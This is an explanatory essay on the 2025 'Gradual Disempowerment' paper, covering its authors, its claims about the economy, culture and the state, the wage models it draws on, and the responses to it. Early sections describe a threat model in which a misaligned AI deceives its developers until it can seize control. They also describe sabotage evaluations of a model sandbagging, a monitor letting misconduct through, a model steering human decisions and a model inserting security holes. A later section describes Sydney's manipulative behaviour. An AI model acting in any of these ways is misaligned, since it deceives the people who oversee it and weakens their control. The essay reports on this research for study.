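# The January 2025 "Gradual Disempowerment" paper and the debate it set off in AI safety

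## What was AI safety worried about before January 2025, and who wrote the paper?

Gradual disempowerment is the permanent loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in many small steps, with no sudden takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues named the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argued that firms, governments and audiences could each have ordinary reasons to prefer machines to people, and that together these preferences could leave humanity with no say over its future, even if no AI system ever rebelled. The paper belongs to AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent serious harm from AI, especially from systems more capable than today's. Before the paper appeared, most of the field had been preparing for something faster and more violent.

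### The two scenarios that held most attention

Alignment is how far a system does what people want. Researchers mostly use the word for AI systems. An aligned assistant does what its user intends, while a misaligned one pursues some other goal, perhaps one that happened to produce the same behaviour during training. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the word to institutions, such as governments and economies, which can be more or less aligned with the people who live in them.

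An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. People could survive, even in comfort, but permanently lose the power to change the course of their civilisation. Kulveit and colleagues count that outcome as an existential catastrophe under the second part of the definition. This is why their paper is part of the literature on extinction even though it doesn't involve machines that kill people.

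According to "Gradual Disempowerment", two scenarios dominated the discussion of AI risk when it was written. One was deliberate misuse, in which a person or group uses a capable AI system to cause harm, for instance by having it plan a cyberattack or help design a biological weapon. The other was abrupt takeover, in which misaligned AI systems seize control suddenly, often after a period of deception. The reasoning behind abrupt takeover is roughly that training leaves a system with a goal its developers did not intend. The system is capable enough to predict that they would retrain it or switch it off if they found out, so it behaves well until it has enough access and ability that nobody could stop it, and then it acts. This makes testing difficult for researchers, because a misaligned system that is waiting to act would behave as well as an aligned one.

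Both stories have a culprit, human or machine, and a moment when the harm happens, and the research they motivated reflects this. Developers test models for dangerous abilities before release, such as breaking into a computer network or guiding a novice through making a pathogen. Other researchers work on honesty, looking for ways to get a model to report what it has computed to be true even when a different answer would please the user more. Some write safety cases, which aviation and nuclear power used long before AI. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system in a particular setting will not cause a disaster.

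David Duvenaud, the last-listed of the paper's six authors, had been doing this sort of work before the paper. He led the Alignment Evals team at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and described its methods on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast on AI safety research. The team wanted evidence that a model could not secretly sabotage human decisions or the monitoring of other models. It began with narrow tests of whether copies of a model could coordinate without communicating and whether a model could misbehave so rarely that nobody would notice.

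These tests turned out badly for two reasons. Nobody knew how hard to make them: copies with plenty of shared context coordinate trivially, and copies with none basically cannot. Narrow scores also refused to add up to a safety case. Duvenaud compared it to claiming that a bank robbery takes level-four lockpicking and level-five social engineering, when an actual robber may need neither. So the team moved to tests of a whole attack, with the human oversight included, and ended up with four:

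- In the sandbagging test, a model conceals a dangerous ability so as to avoid the restrictions that would follow if its developer knew of it.
- In the oversight test, a model whose job is to monitor another model lets misconduct through.
- In the decision test, a model summarises a large body of material for a person and tries to steer that person to a bad decision.
- In the coding test, a model writes useful code over several exchanges and slips a security hole into it.

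In the decision test, the models used obvious tactics, such as dwelling on an option's drawbacks and arguing weakly for its merits, and the people mostly noticed. Duvenaud told Filan that the tests provided little evidence compared with the public's wide everyday experience with the same models. He also said that people would have no chance of catching a misleading summary if the source were tens of thousands of pages long.

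All four tests look for a model that is trying to do something wrong. They would find nothing if every model did as its owner asked and employers stopped hiring people, because they were not designed to detect that kind of harm. A laboratory could therefore pass every check then in use and learn nothing about the danger that Duvenaud and his co-authors later described.

### Where the debate takes place

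"Gradual Disempowerment" was posted on 28 January 2025 to arXiv, an open repository where researchers share manuscripts before peer review or without it, and was revised the next day. Its authors filed it under "Computers and Society". arXiv's moderators check that a submission is the right kind of document but do not peer-review it. Much of the review in AI safety takes place publicly after a paper is posted, on a few websites with overlapping readerships.

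LessWrong is a discussion forum that grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on rationality and the dangers of AI. The Alignment Forum is its smaller sister site for more technical work. Only approved members can post there, and their posts also appear on LessWrong. The EA Forum, which runs on the same software as LessWrong, serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. The movement's donors have funded a good deal of AI safety research.

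Readers on these sites vote posts up or down, and the total is the post's karma. Votes from users with a lot of karma count for more. The front page ranks posts by karma and lowers them as they age, so a post that does well in its first day or two is seen by many more people, who can then vote for it, while one that starts slowly tends to be seen by few. LessWrong's moderators also choose a few posts to feature and send to subscribers. Karma therefore measures what a particular group of readers found worth reading that week. It is a poor guide to how many of them agreed, which is why LessWrong has a separate agreement vote for comments.

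On 4 February 2025, a week after the paper came out, an audio feed of LessWrong's curated and popular posts carried a four-minute reading of Kulveit and colleagues' announcement. Another audio feed, named for a 30-karma threshold, later carried a follow-up, Douglas's *Gradual Disempowerment Concrete Research Projects*.

The debate also took place in newsletters and podcasts. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long and closely read newsletter on AI, responded to the paper with *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, also posted on LessWrong. In August 2025 Rob Wiblin interviewed Duvenaud at length for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers with a large social benefit, and included a summary in his EA Forum post of the episode. In September 2025 David Krueger, who wrote the paper with Duvenaud and four others, appeared on the Nonzero podcast. Its host, Robert Wright, is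 a journalist and author whose audience comes mostly from outside AI, and he had Krueger on to present gradual disempowerment as an alternative to Yudkowsky's picture of AI takeover.

Someone who follows AI safety may meet the same argument as a paper, a forum post, a reading of that post, a newsletter and a podcast, all within a few months. Replies appear within days, sometimes from people who know the subject very well, and no editor reviews them first. All this makes it hard to tell wide interest in an argument from repeated interest within one community.

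### The six authors

Jan Kulveit and Raymond Douglas are listed first on the paper, as equal contributors. The paper lists Kulveit's affiliation as ACS, the Alignment of Complex Systems research group at Charles University in Prague, and Douglas's as Telic Research. But Douglas describes himself in his forum profile as a researcher at ACS, working on agency and optimisation and on how society will work "once the ais are everywhere".

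Nora Ammann's affiliation on the paper is ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which the British government set up to fund ambitious research. After the paper came out, she discussed coups and political economy after AGI with Rose Hadshar in Forethought's podcast episode *Checks, Balances, and Power Concentration*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less any mental work a person can.) Hadshar works at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Deger Turan's affiliations are the AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit, and Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts.

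The remaining two are professors of machine learning. Krueger listed his affiliations as the University of Montreal and Mila, the AI research institute there. He previously held a post at Cambridge. *David Krueger*, a profile by the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), describes his aim as reducing the risk of human extinction from AI through technical research, outreach, governance work and advocacy. Duvenaud told Wiblin that Krueger goes to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, in a T-shirt that reads "Just don't build AGI", and hands out stickers.

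Duvenaud has taught at the University of Toronto since 2016. Machine-learning researchers know him for neural ODEs, a type of neural network that replaces a stack of separate layers with one continuous process governed by a differential equation. He told Filan that around 2017 he and his Toronto colleague Roger Grosse decided to try to contribute to AI safety, and both took on doctoral students to work on it. This eventually led to a year-and-a-half sabbatical at Anthropic. Forethought, which has also interviewed him, says he was on the Alignment Science team there.

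### How Duvenaud came to the question

Filan released his conversation with Duvenaud on 1 March 2025, a month after the paper, but almost certainly recorded it before the paper came out, most likely in autumn 2024. They spoke at a Bay Area workshop held by FAR.AI, a non-profit safety organisation, in the week Duvenaud's sabbatical ended. Duvenaud described the sabotage work, which Anthropic had published in October 2024, as recent, and he did not mention a paper on disempowerment. The conversation is therefore a fair record of what he thought before the paper existed.

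Duvenaud told Filan that for several years he had been asking people who worked on technical safety what the plan was if the field solved alignment, built very capable AGI and avoided any catastrophe. People would presumably lose their jobs, or do make-work, in a civilisation that no longer needed them and had some incentive to push them gradually aside. He compared them to a nature preserve on land that could be farmed, or to residents of an old people's home, because nobody wishes them ill but they use resources that others could put to work. He also thought it was a good time to change subject, since alignment research at Anthropic had been small and experimental when he arrived and now had plenty of capable people. Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, had just published an essay saying that technical alignment was no longer especially neglected. Duvenaud agreed that this was true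 in relative terms, and thought that the question of what comes after AGI was neglected.

Filan raised the natural objection that people will own the AIs and can tell them to prevent anything bad that is about to happen. Duvenaud answered with an analogy to monkeys who have devoted human activists on their side. The activists win parks and protections, so the monkeys are better off with them than without. But activists do not accumulate power the way firms and states do, because they spend their effort on beings who produce nothing. The park survives while land is plentiful, but once land is scarce, someone has to tell a family that it cannot build a house for its children because the space belongs to the monkeys. Duvenaud thought perfectly aligned AIs would be in the activists' position and would be squeezed out like the people they served, only more slowly.

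Filan pointed out that if all the AIs were aligned, it would be as if every human were an animal-rights activist, and it is much less clear who would then squeeze people out. The disagreement is over whether looking after people conflicts with growing as fast as possible, and how strongly. Duvenaud argued that if it does, people are in an unstable position, because they will not be able to strike, stage a coup or organise politically to reverse changes that go against them. He did not estimate how steep the trade-off would be, and he granted that humanity might keep the Earth as a reserve. But he worried that this protection might come too late, just as suburbs can cover the forest beside a city before the city is rich and organised enough to create a green belt.

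Later, when he spoke to Wiblin, his account centred on the government. He said he had started by asking people at the labs how an aligned AGI would come to be running anything, since the state would surely demand a version that never refused an order. He may well have asked both questions, but they point to different dangers. In the earlier account, the economy gradually stops serving people who are no longer useful to it, and in the later one, someone in office takes control of the obedient machines.

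Neither AI companies nor universities were an obvious place to work on gradual disempowerment. Duvenaud told Wiblin that many people at the AI companies agreed it was a huge problem but could not see what a single company should do about it, since company safety commitments deal with acute catastrophes. At his university, he said, most of the colleagues who took AGI seriously had left for those companies, and those who stayed, in his view, tended to dismiss it. He said tenure let him work on something that most people around him thought mistaken and in which he claimed no particular expertise.

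None of this settles who first proposed writing a paper, and Duvenaud's interviews describe only how he came to it himself. They do show that the focus on culture, one of the paper's three main subjects along with the economy and the state, did not come from him. Culture does not come up in his short conversation with Filan, and he told Wiblin that Kulveit had pushed for it and worked out the argument.

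## How does the paper say people would lose influence over the economy, culture and the state?

Economies, cultures and governments mostly give people things they want, and "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that they do so largely because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and beliefs survive only while people hold them. Kulveit and colleagues call the economy, culture and the state societal systems, meaning large structures that people shape and that shape people's lives in return. They worry that AI could take over people's roles in all three, and that these systems would then stop giving people much of what they want, without anyone having chosen that outcome.

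### The six claims

They lay the argument out as six claims, in this order:

1. People take part in large societal systems, such as governments and markets, whose results shape the future. These systems are fairly well aligned with people, meaning that they mostly reward and produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that this will last.
2. Two things keep them aligned. People steer them on purpose, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
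3. If the systems come to rely less on human labour and thought, both of these weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do and so widen the gap.
5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can worsen it in the others. A company can turn money into political influence, for example, and use the influence to make more money.
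6. If the systems drift far enough, especially if they drift together, people will end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

The argument depends on the two kinds of alignment in the second claim. Explicit alignment is deliberate steering, as when voters remove a government or a shopper stops buying from a company whose conduct she dislikes. Implicit alignment needs no such intention. A factory owner who cares nothing for his workers still has to pay them enough to stay and keep them healthy enough to work. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit alignment has the larger effect, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

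Explicit alignment depends partly on implicit alignment. A strike is a deliberate act, but it works only because the employer needs the strikers. If AI removed that need, workers could still walk out, but it would have no effect. "Gradual Disempowerment" therefore predicts that losing implicit alignment would weaken explicit alignment as well.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that even the worst regimes ran on human labour, which gave people some hold over them and eventually brought them down if they failed to meet basic needs. An economy or state that ran on machines would lack this limit on how badly it could treat people. The paper acknowledges that governments have seized property, revoked rights and organised genocide, and it does not claim that today's institutions are just or satisfy everyone.

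Nobody has seen the floor removed, so there is no direct evidence for the third claim. "Gradual Disempowerment" has to rely on partial cases, which are much stronger for some societal systems than for others.

### The economy

People do most of the producing and buying in the economy, and they can afford to buy because they produce. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at around 70% of American gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) and the share of GDP that pays for labour at around 60%. They give the example of a cup of coffee. Farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas all help to bring it to the customer, mostly out of self-interest, and she can pay for it because she does something useful for somebody else.

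The spending figure is roughly right for recent decades. Consumer spending was 67.9% of US GDP in 2024, up from about 60% in the 1960s, according to *Shares of gross domestic product*, a table from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The lowest share since 1929 was 48.4% in 1944, when the government was buying for the war. So an economy can devote most of its output to something other than what consumers want, though in 1944 it still needed people to do the work.

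Past machines either made workers more productive or took over narrow jobs such as weaving, washing clothes and arithmetic, and people moved on to the harder work around them, such as deciding what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues, following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, argue that AI could be different because it may come to do the harder work too. If no such work remains for people, most income would no longer go to workers, and they would lose the means to buy things. AI would also take over decisions that people now make, such as whom a firm hires, where it invests and which product a shopper sees first.

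People would also lose their deliberate ways of influencing the economy. Strikers would have no leverage once employers could replace them with AI, boycotts would matter less as consumers' share of spending shrank, and industries that many people refuse to work in could use machines instead. "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that close supervision is unlikely to solve the problem, since AI labour might be too fast, too large in scale and too complex for people to oversee. It adds that some AI systems might in effect own themselves.

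All of this depends on AI becoming better than people at nearly every kind of mental work, which is conjecture. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual-risk scenarios, objects that Kulveit and colleagues adopt the idea of uninterrupted technological progress. Their argument does require continued progress, but not a sudden leap.

#### Why firms would make the change

Kulveit and colleagues give four drivers, none of which requires employers to wish anyone ill. The most obvious is competitive pressure. If AI makes faster and better decisions about suppliers and investment, a company that insists on human approval at each step will be slower than a rival that doesn't, and it may go under. AI is also easier to scale than human labor. A human expert takes years to train and can't be copied, but a company can copy a model for the price of the computing and run it day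 and night anywhere in the world. Investors have good reason to prefer a business that can grow this way.

Governance gaps widen the cost difference between human workers and AI. An employer must pay a human worker at least the minimum wage, provide safe conditions and make social security contributions, but has few comparable duties when using an AI system. The person can therefore cost more even when both do equal work.

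The remaining driver, anticipatory disinvestment, can begin before AI does the work well. A student who expects AI to translate everything in ten years has little reason to spend five years learning Japanese, and a firm that expects the same has little reason to train her. Human translators become scarce, and the firm turns to AI partly because it has few alternatives left. This could happen even if AI turns out worse than they expected.

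#### The wage curve

"Gradual Disempowerment" illustrates what might happen to pay with a figure in which wages rise for a while, then collapse before machines have taken over every task. The idea comes from simulations in Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024).

Korinek and Suh break work down into tiny tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine would need to do each one. People can do any task, but machines can do only those below a threshold, which rises as computing power grows. Φ is the fraction of tasks below the threshold, K is the stock of machines and L is the supply of labour. They assume that tasks complement one another, so plenty of one does not make up for a shortage of another.

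Labour earns a high wage in this model because it is the bottleneck. The machines spread over the automated tasks, K/Φ to each, and the workers spread over the rest, L/(1−Φ) to each. Every advance of the line makes the economy more productive, which pushes wages up, but it also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which pushes wages down. The wage stays above the return on machines as long as

L/(1−Φ) < K/Φ.

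Labour is no longer scarcer than machinery once there is as much labour for each human task as machinery for each automated one. An extra worker then adds only as much as an extra machine would, and the wage has fallen to match. Korinek and Suh start their simulations with 4.6 units of machinery, 1 unit of labour and 60.8% of tasks automated, which gives about 7.6 units of machinery for each automated task and 2.6 units of labour for each human one. If nobody built more machines, the two amounts would be equal when automation reached 82% of tasks. People would still do the other 18%, at a much lower wage.

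In the full model, people build more machines, which makes labour relatively scarce again, so the outcome depends on whether automation outpaces investment. In the scenario that the paper's figure resembles, it does, and machines can do every task within 20 years. Wages grow slightly, collapse, and then stay equal to the return on capital while the economy grows at 18% a year. The economists' starting values imply a wage of about 1.4 in the model's units, which falls to 0.5 in the collapse, a loss of nearly two thirds.

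That is one scenario of four. In another, machines take over a constant 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and wages keep rising indefinitely at about the pace rich countries have seen for a century. In a third, a burst of automation leaves many tasks that are hard to automate, and wages collapse but begin to recover after about nine years. The last is a faster version of the first, with full automation in five years instead of 20 and wages falling after about three. Korinek's shorter account, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), traces the differences to how complex human work is, which nobody knows well, and how fast AI improves. The 20-year and five-year timelines come from the range that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave in 2023 for the arrival of human-level AI. The curve starts from a realistic labour share of 66%, but it is theoretical and not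 a forecast.

Korinek and Suh's model also leaves out how ownership of the machines is divided, which matters a great deal to Kulveit and colleagues. In its main version, a single representative household supplies all the labour and owns all the machines, so the household gets richer when wages collapse. Korinek and Suh show how people could stop earning a living from work, but whether they would also lose their income depends on who owns the machines.

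#### Relative and absolute loss

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of economic disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps living on dividends, government payments or a universal basic income, but their share of economic influence shrinks. GDP grows, but an increasing share goes to computing infrastructure and calculations that serve no human purpose. They consider this an enormous loss even if living standards never fall, because people could no longer direct resources to the ends they choose. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich.

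Relative disempowerment can be close to absolute disempowerment, as some illustrative numbers, which are not forecasts, show. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays 60 of it in wages. AI then raises output to 1,000, while labour's share falls to 9%. Workers now earn 90, which is 50% more than before, but they are relatively disempowered because their share of output has fallen from 60%. If 30 of the original 60 went on food, housing and energy, and the prices of these rise fivefold because data centres and automated factories are bidding for the same land and power, the same goods now cost 150. Workers can no longer afford them, even though their pay has risen.

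If necessities double in price and other prices stay the same, everything the workers used to buy costs 90, and they are no better off than before. If necessities triple in price, they use up the whole wage, and beyond that workers have to go without some of them.

This ignores capital income and transfers, both of which Kulveit and colleagues allow for. Somebody receives the other 910, and even after the fivefold rise, transferring 90 of it to the workers, or 9% of output, would let them buy everything they used to. The economy could easily afford to support people, but the danger is that whoever controls the 910 may no longer have a reason to do so.

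"Gradual Disempowerment" describes other routes to absolute loss. Firms might stop maintaining the infrastructure and supply chains that only human customers need, so that some goods become more expensive and then disappear. Markets might also become so fast and complicated that people couldn't take part in them or regulate them. The paper compares people in that position to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. Even then, some things might be very cheap, such as entertainment in virtual worlds or drugs that keep people in a pleasant mood.

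There is some theoretical support for the idea that scarce resources could hurt workers. When Korinek and Suh add a factor in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, to their model, automation eventually outpaces investment however many difficult tasks remain. In their simulation of this, wages peak after about ten years, even in the scenario where they would otherwise rise forever.

### Labour's share in the statistics

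Kulveit and colleagues wrote that labour's share of American GDP had stayed remarkably stable at around 60% for over a century. The data support the rough level of 60% better than the claim that it was stable. The paper cites the Penn World Table, an international economic database, whose American series (available from FRED as *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices*) begins only in 1950. Labour's share was 62.8% that year, peaked at 64.9% in 1970 and was still 64% in 2001. It has been below 60% in every year but one since 2009, and the 56.8% for 2023 is the lowest in the series.

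Newer figures, which measure slightly different things, are lower still. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes labor's share for nonfarm businesses, which leaves out government and non-profit bodies and covers about three quarters of GDP. BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put the preliminary figure for the second quarter of 2026 at 52.9%, the lowest since the series began in 1947, and the bureau revised it to 52.8% a month later. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, charts the same series from a high of 66.2% at the end of 1960. A third measure compares employees' pay and benefits with all national income. Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy* gives it as 49.6% for the third quarter of 2026, which puts the year on course to be the first since 1929 in which workers receive less than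 half.

The decline in workers' share of income began in the 1970s and sped up in the 2000s, so it started too early to be the paper's mechanism at work. Economists usually blame cheaper computing, globalisation, the rise of very large and profitable firms, and weaker unions. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, reports the view of Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, that the recent gains in productivity predate AI. AI may turn out to have caused some of the latest fall, but nobody has shown that it did.

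The decline in labour's share also complicates the contrast that "Gradual Disempowerment" draws between AI and earlier technologies, which always left people a place in production. If cheap computing was already reducing that share, the break with the past is less sharp than the paper suggests.

"Gradual Disempowerment" also predicts that a falling labour share will reduce what households can spend, unless there is unprecedented redistribution. In the United States, however, consumer spending rose from 60.3% to 67.7% of GDP between 1970 and 2023, while labour's share fell by about eight points in the Penn World Table. Households also live on dividends, pensions, benefits and borrowing. But a fall of eight points over half a century is only a weak test of what would happen if labour's share approached zero.

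### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly, to cover beliefs, practices, values, art and media. Following the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson, they treat ideas and customs as things that spread from person to person, vary as they go, and persist or die out, somewhat as genes do. Some, such as recipes, crafts and ways of settling disputes, spread because they help the people who adopt them. Others behave more like parasites, spreading because they exploit human weaknesses or because somebody enforces them.

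Ideas have needed people to hold and spread them, and this kept culture roughly aligned with people. Helpful ideas did well because the communities that held them did well, and harmful ideas could do only limited damage because a creed that ordered all its followers to starve would die out with them. People also steer culture on purpose, through schools, criticism, content moderation and the promotion of particular values.

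Ideologies have driven people to genocide without dying out, so culture's need for human hosts has prevented only the most extreme harm. "Gradual Disempowerment" acknowledges another difficulty, which is that culture shapes what people want as well as responding to it. Modern Western ideas of individual freedom, for example, would have baffled most societies in history. If AI changes what people want, a test of whether culture satisfies their wants might detect nothing wrong. Kulveit and colleagues reply that one can still study whether a cultural pattern is good or bad for people's welfare.

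The printing press, the video camera and web analytics changed how culture spreads, but people still made the content, chose it and passed it on. AI could do all three. It already suggests phrasing to writers, makes songs and pictures on request, and holds conversations. In time, AI systems might talk mostly to one another, and an idea that ruined its human followers could persist because machines kept repeating it.

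The authors expect people to adopt AI in culture for reasons that are easy to sympathise with:

- AI offers patience, affection and attention that many people cannot get from others. Some already have AI romantic partners or describe a chatbot as a close friend, and AI can tutor or counsel far more people than human professionals could. It is also cheap and can tailor a story or a picture to one person.
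- People have not yet learnt to protect themselves. Society took decades to become wary of spam, online radicalisation and addictive games, and it will need time to develop what the authors call cultural antibodies against deepfakes and persuasive bots.
- Once a large part of public conversation and entertainment passes through AI, anyone who avoids it loses touch. The authors compare this to needing a lawyer in order to deal with the legal system.

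If AI systems create, choose and pass on much of culture, the ideas that spread most may be those that AI systems can easily understand and transmit, or that benefit them. The output of today's models also ends up in the training data of later ones, which can reinforce the patterns in that output.

"Gradual Disempowerment" treats "Sydney", a personality that emerged in Microsoft's search chatbot Bing Chat in early 2023, as an early example of culture that persists because machines reproduce it easily. Sydney was emotionally volatile, defensive about its identity and sometimes manipulative or hostile. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and companies trained later models on data that included those accounts. Kulveit and colleagues report that other companies' models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, slip into Sydney-like behaviour after a few lines of prompting,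 and that vendors now usually adjust their products to prevent it.

Sydney is a real but partial example, because people did most of the spreading, finding the conversations funny or alarming. For its claim about Llama, "Gradual Disempowerment" cites a pseudonymous writer, xlr8harder, rather than a controlled experiment, and it says the actual harm was small. The case supports the idea that a pattern can pass from one generation of models to the next through public writing, but it is not evidence that such patterns crowd out human culture.

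The other change is speed, which would matter even if people still did all the choosing. Companies already test versions of a page against each other and use recommendation algorithms to keep people watching. With far more computing power, AI could search for psychological weak points much more thoroughly, and could refine conspiracy theories or absolute moral creeds until they spread very well. Societies usually learn that an idea is harmful by living with it for a while, and they would have less time to do so. Customs that took centuries to balance competing interests could also give way quickly to something with more immediate appeal. How much further AI could push the existing techniques is a guess.

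In the relative form of cultural loss, human culture flourishes but becomes marginal. "Gradual Disempowerment" compares this to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, many of whose artists now have better tools and wider audiences than their ancestors did, while their cultures have little influence in the states around them. AI would make most of the stories, news and lessons for a human audience, and human artists would survive in niches or direct the machines. Some might write mainly to please AI readers, as people now tailor videos to recommendation algorithms. The paper grants that this is "not obviously bad in and of itself", but its concern is that people would be less able to correct a harmful drift.

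The comparison with the colonization of Indigenous cultures fits the outcome better than the process. Colonists marginalized those cultures through conquest, dispossession and forced schooling, whereas the paper describes people choosing AI products because they are more convenient.

In the absolute form of disempowerment, culture either moves beyond what people can understand and stops benefiting them, or becomes harmful. Networks of AI systems might use people as a resource in ideological battles they barely follow, or hold their attention with stimuli far stronger than today's social media. At the extreme, culture would operate mostly between AI systems, and the remaining human part would serve to manage people's behaviour. This is the most speculative part of the paper, and none of it has a close precedent.

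### The state

States have historically needed citizens for labour, taxes and military service. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need made states more responsive. A ruler who wants an educated workforce has reason to build schools, and one who wants a motivated mass army has reason to extend political rights. Autocrats are under some of the same pressure, because they need people to staff their police and have to fear an uprising or a coup. "Gradual Disempowerment" suggests that investment in education and the rule of law helped to produce democracy in South Korea and Taiwan after two generations.

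Elections explicitly align states with their citizens, but "Gradual Disempowerment" suggests that the implicit alignment created by states' dependence on people may matter more. Even collecting taxes and keeping order depend on most people complying without force. History offers evidence for this view, though scholars interpret it differently. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan, whose work the paper cites, traces much of mass education to rulers who feared unrest and wanted obedient subjects. That still fits the claim that states act out of dependence on their people, but this dependence doesn't always lead them to treat people well.

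AI could remove the state's dependence on its citizens in several ways. "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented. It compares such a state to a rentier state, which lives on income from a natural resource, usually oil, instead of taxing what its people earn.

A government that depends on income tax has to persuade or force millions of people to hand over part of their pay, and taxpayers can demand a say in return. A government with oil wells needs far fewer people to raise money. It can leave most citizens largely untaxed, keep them content with subsidies and cheap fuel, and pay for a large security force, which leaves them with less bargaining power. Profits from AI could have the same effect, because the government's money would come from a few companies and it would not need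 contributions from most citizens.

The comparison with oil states is only an analogy, but it is the nearest thing the paper has to an observed case of a state that needs its people less. Many oil states are autocratic, but many were autocratic before they found oil, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to oil. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil and has stayed one. On the other hand, the comparison may understate the danger, because oil replaces only taxpayers. The rulers of an oil state still rely on soldiers, police officers and clerks, who can refuse an order, leak a document or change sides.

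AI could also replace the people who carry out surveillance and policing. This work takes many people, any of whom might decide that things have gone too far and refuse to continue. If machines did the watching and enforcing, a government would no longer have to worry about such refusals, and an uprising would have far less chance of winning over the troops. The need for human officials has limited what governments can do, in democracies and dictatorships alike.

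People could also lose influence over the law. Officials might use AI to draft, interpret and apply rules, which could then grow in number and complexity until nobody could follow them unaided. Citizens would keep their formal rights, but would need AI systems to find out what the law required and to contest decisions.

Governments have much the same motives as firms for adopting AI. It could make administration cheaper and faster and improve security, and a state that holds back may fall behind its rivals in wealth and military strength. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist such pressures to eventually lose out to those who don't.

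If people lose influence over the state only in relative terms, it may still serve them better than any government does now. Hospitals run well, benefits arrive on time and elections take place on schedule, but election results affect less and less because the state's income, staff and advice no longer come from the voters. If the loss is absolute, people cannot secure basic freedoms or protection against the state, and nobody in it needs their cooperation enough to give in to their demands. No modern state has reached either condition, so both are extrapolations from the arguments about tax and security.

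The state also decides whether workers lose only their relative share of the economy or can also buy less than before. In the illustration above, transferring 9% of output to workers would have let them buy everything they used to, and governments usually make transfers of that kind. They have done so partly because they needed the recipients as workers, soldiers or taxpayers. A government funded by AI profits would have fewer practical reasons to make these transfers, even though it would have more to give away than any government before it.

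## Why does the paper expect checks to fail, and what does it propose?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state could just as easily make one another worse as restrain one another, which they call mutual reinforcement. They accept that it is natural to object, because people in a democracy expect one part of society to restrain another. If firms stop needing workers, voters can elect a government that taxes the firms and supports the unemployed, and if the government ignores its citizens, journalists and public opinion can turn against it. The paper gives three reasons for expecting mutual reinforcement instead.

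### Why the systems would not correct one another

The links between these systems don't inherently favour people. A company can spend money lobbying for safer roads or for weaker safety rules, and a government can run schools that teach children to argue or to obey. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of tobacco, where influence ran both ways. Cigarette companies spent their profits on glamorous advertising, on research that cast doubt on the link with cancer, and on politicians. Doctors and campaigners later turned public opinion against smoking, and governments taxed cigarettes and restricted the advertising.

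Tobacco is a slightly awkward example for a pessimist because the correction did come, though slowly. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in 1950, but the American companies didn't reach their big settlement with the states until 1998. The people who forced the change were voters, jurors and customers, whose influence the companies couldn't do without or replace. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that profit from replacing people to win over governments and the public as the tobacco companies did. This time, the firms' opponents would be losing their jobs and spending power while they fought back.

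Even when one system successfully corrects another, people can end up less secure because they depend more on the system doing the correcting. For example, if AI took over most work and profits soared, voters might elect a government that taxed the profits and paid everyone an income. Nobody would go hungry, but people would lose the influence they once had over their employers. They would have influence only over the government, which would no longer need them as taxpayers.

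The illustration above, in which output rises from 100 to 1,000 and wages only from 60 to 90, can put rough numbers on this. Suppose the state takes a third of wages and a quarter of all other income. Before AI, it collects 20 from wages and 10 from other income, so two thirds of its revenue depends on people having jobs. Afterwards, it collects 30 from wages and about 228 from other income, so wages provide only about 12% of its revenue. It then pays workers the 90 they need to keep up with prices, which is 60 more than they pay in taxes. The government now has a financial reason to cut the payments, and the firms that supply most of its revenue have a reason to ask it to.

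Mowshowitz agrees with nearly everything in the paper, but in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* he doubts that the link between tax and representation is crucial. He cites Mitt Romney's 2012 campaign remarks about the 47% of Americans who paid no federal income tax. Those people could still vote, and many received benefits. Mowshowitz thinks ordinary people have influence because of what they could do if the system failed them badly enough, such as strike, rebel or not turn up for work. If he is right, the tax figures above measure the wrong thing, and what matters is how much a government would lose if its people stopped cooperating. He expects AI to reduce that loss too, so he reaches the same conclusion as the paper.

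Pensioners are a problem for both versions. Most have stopped working and few could fight effectively, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote and partly because workers expect to grow old. Votes alone may therefore protect people better than the burden-shifting argument suggests, at least while governments still rely on human officials to carry out what voters decide.

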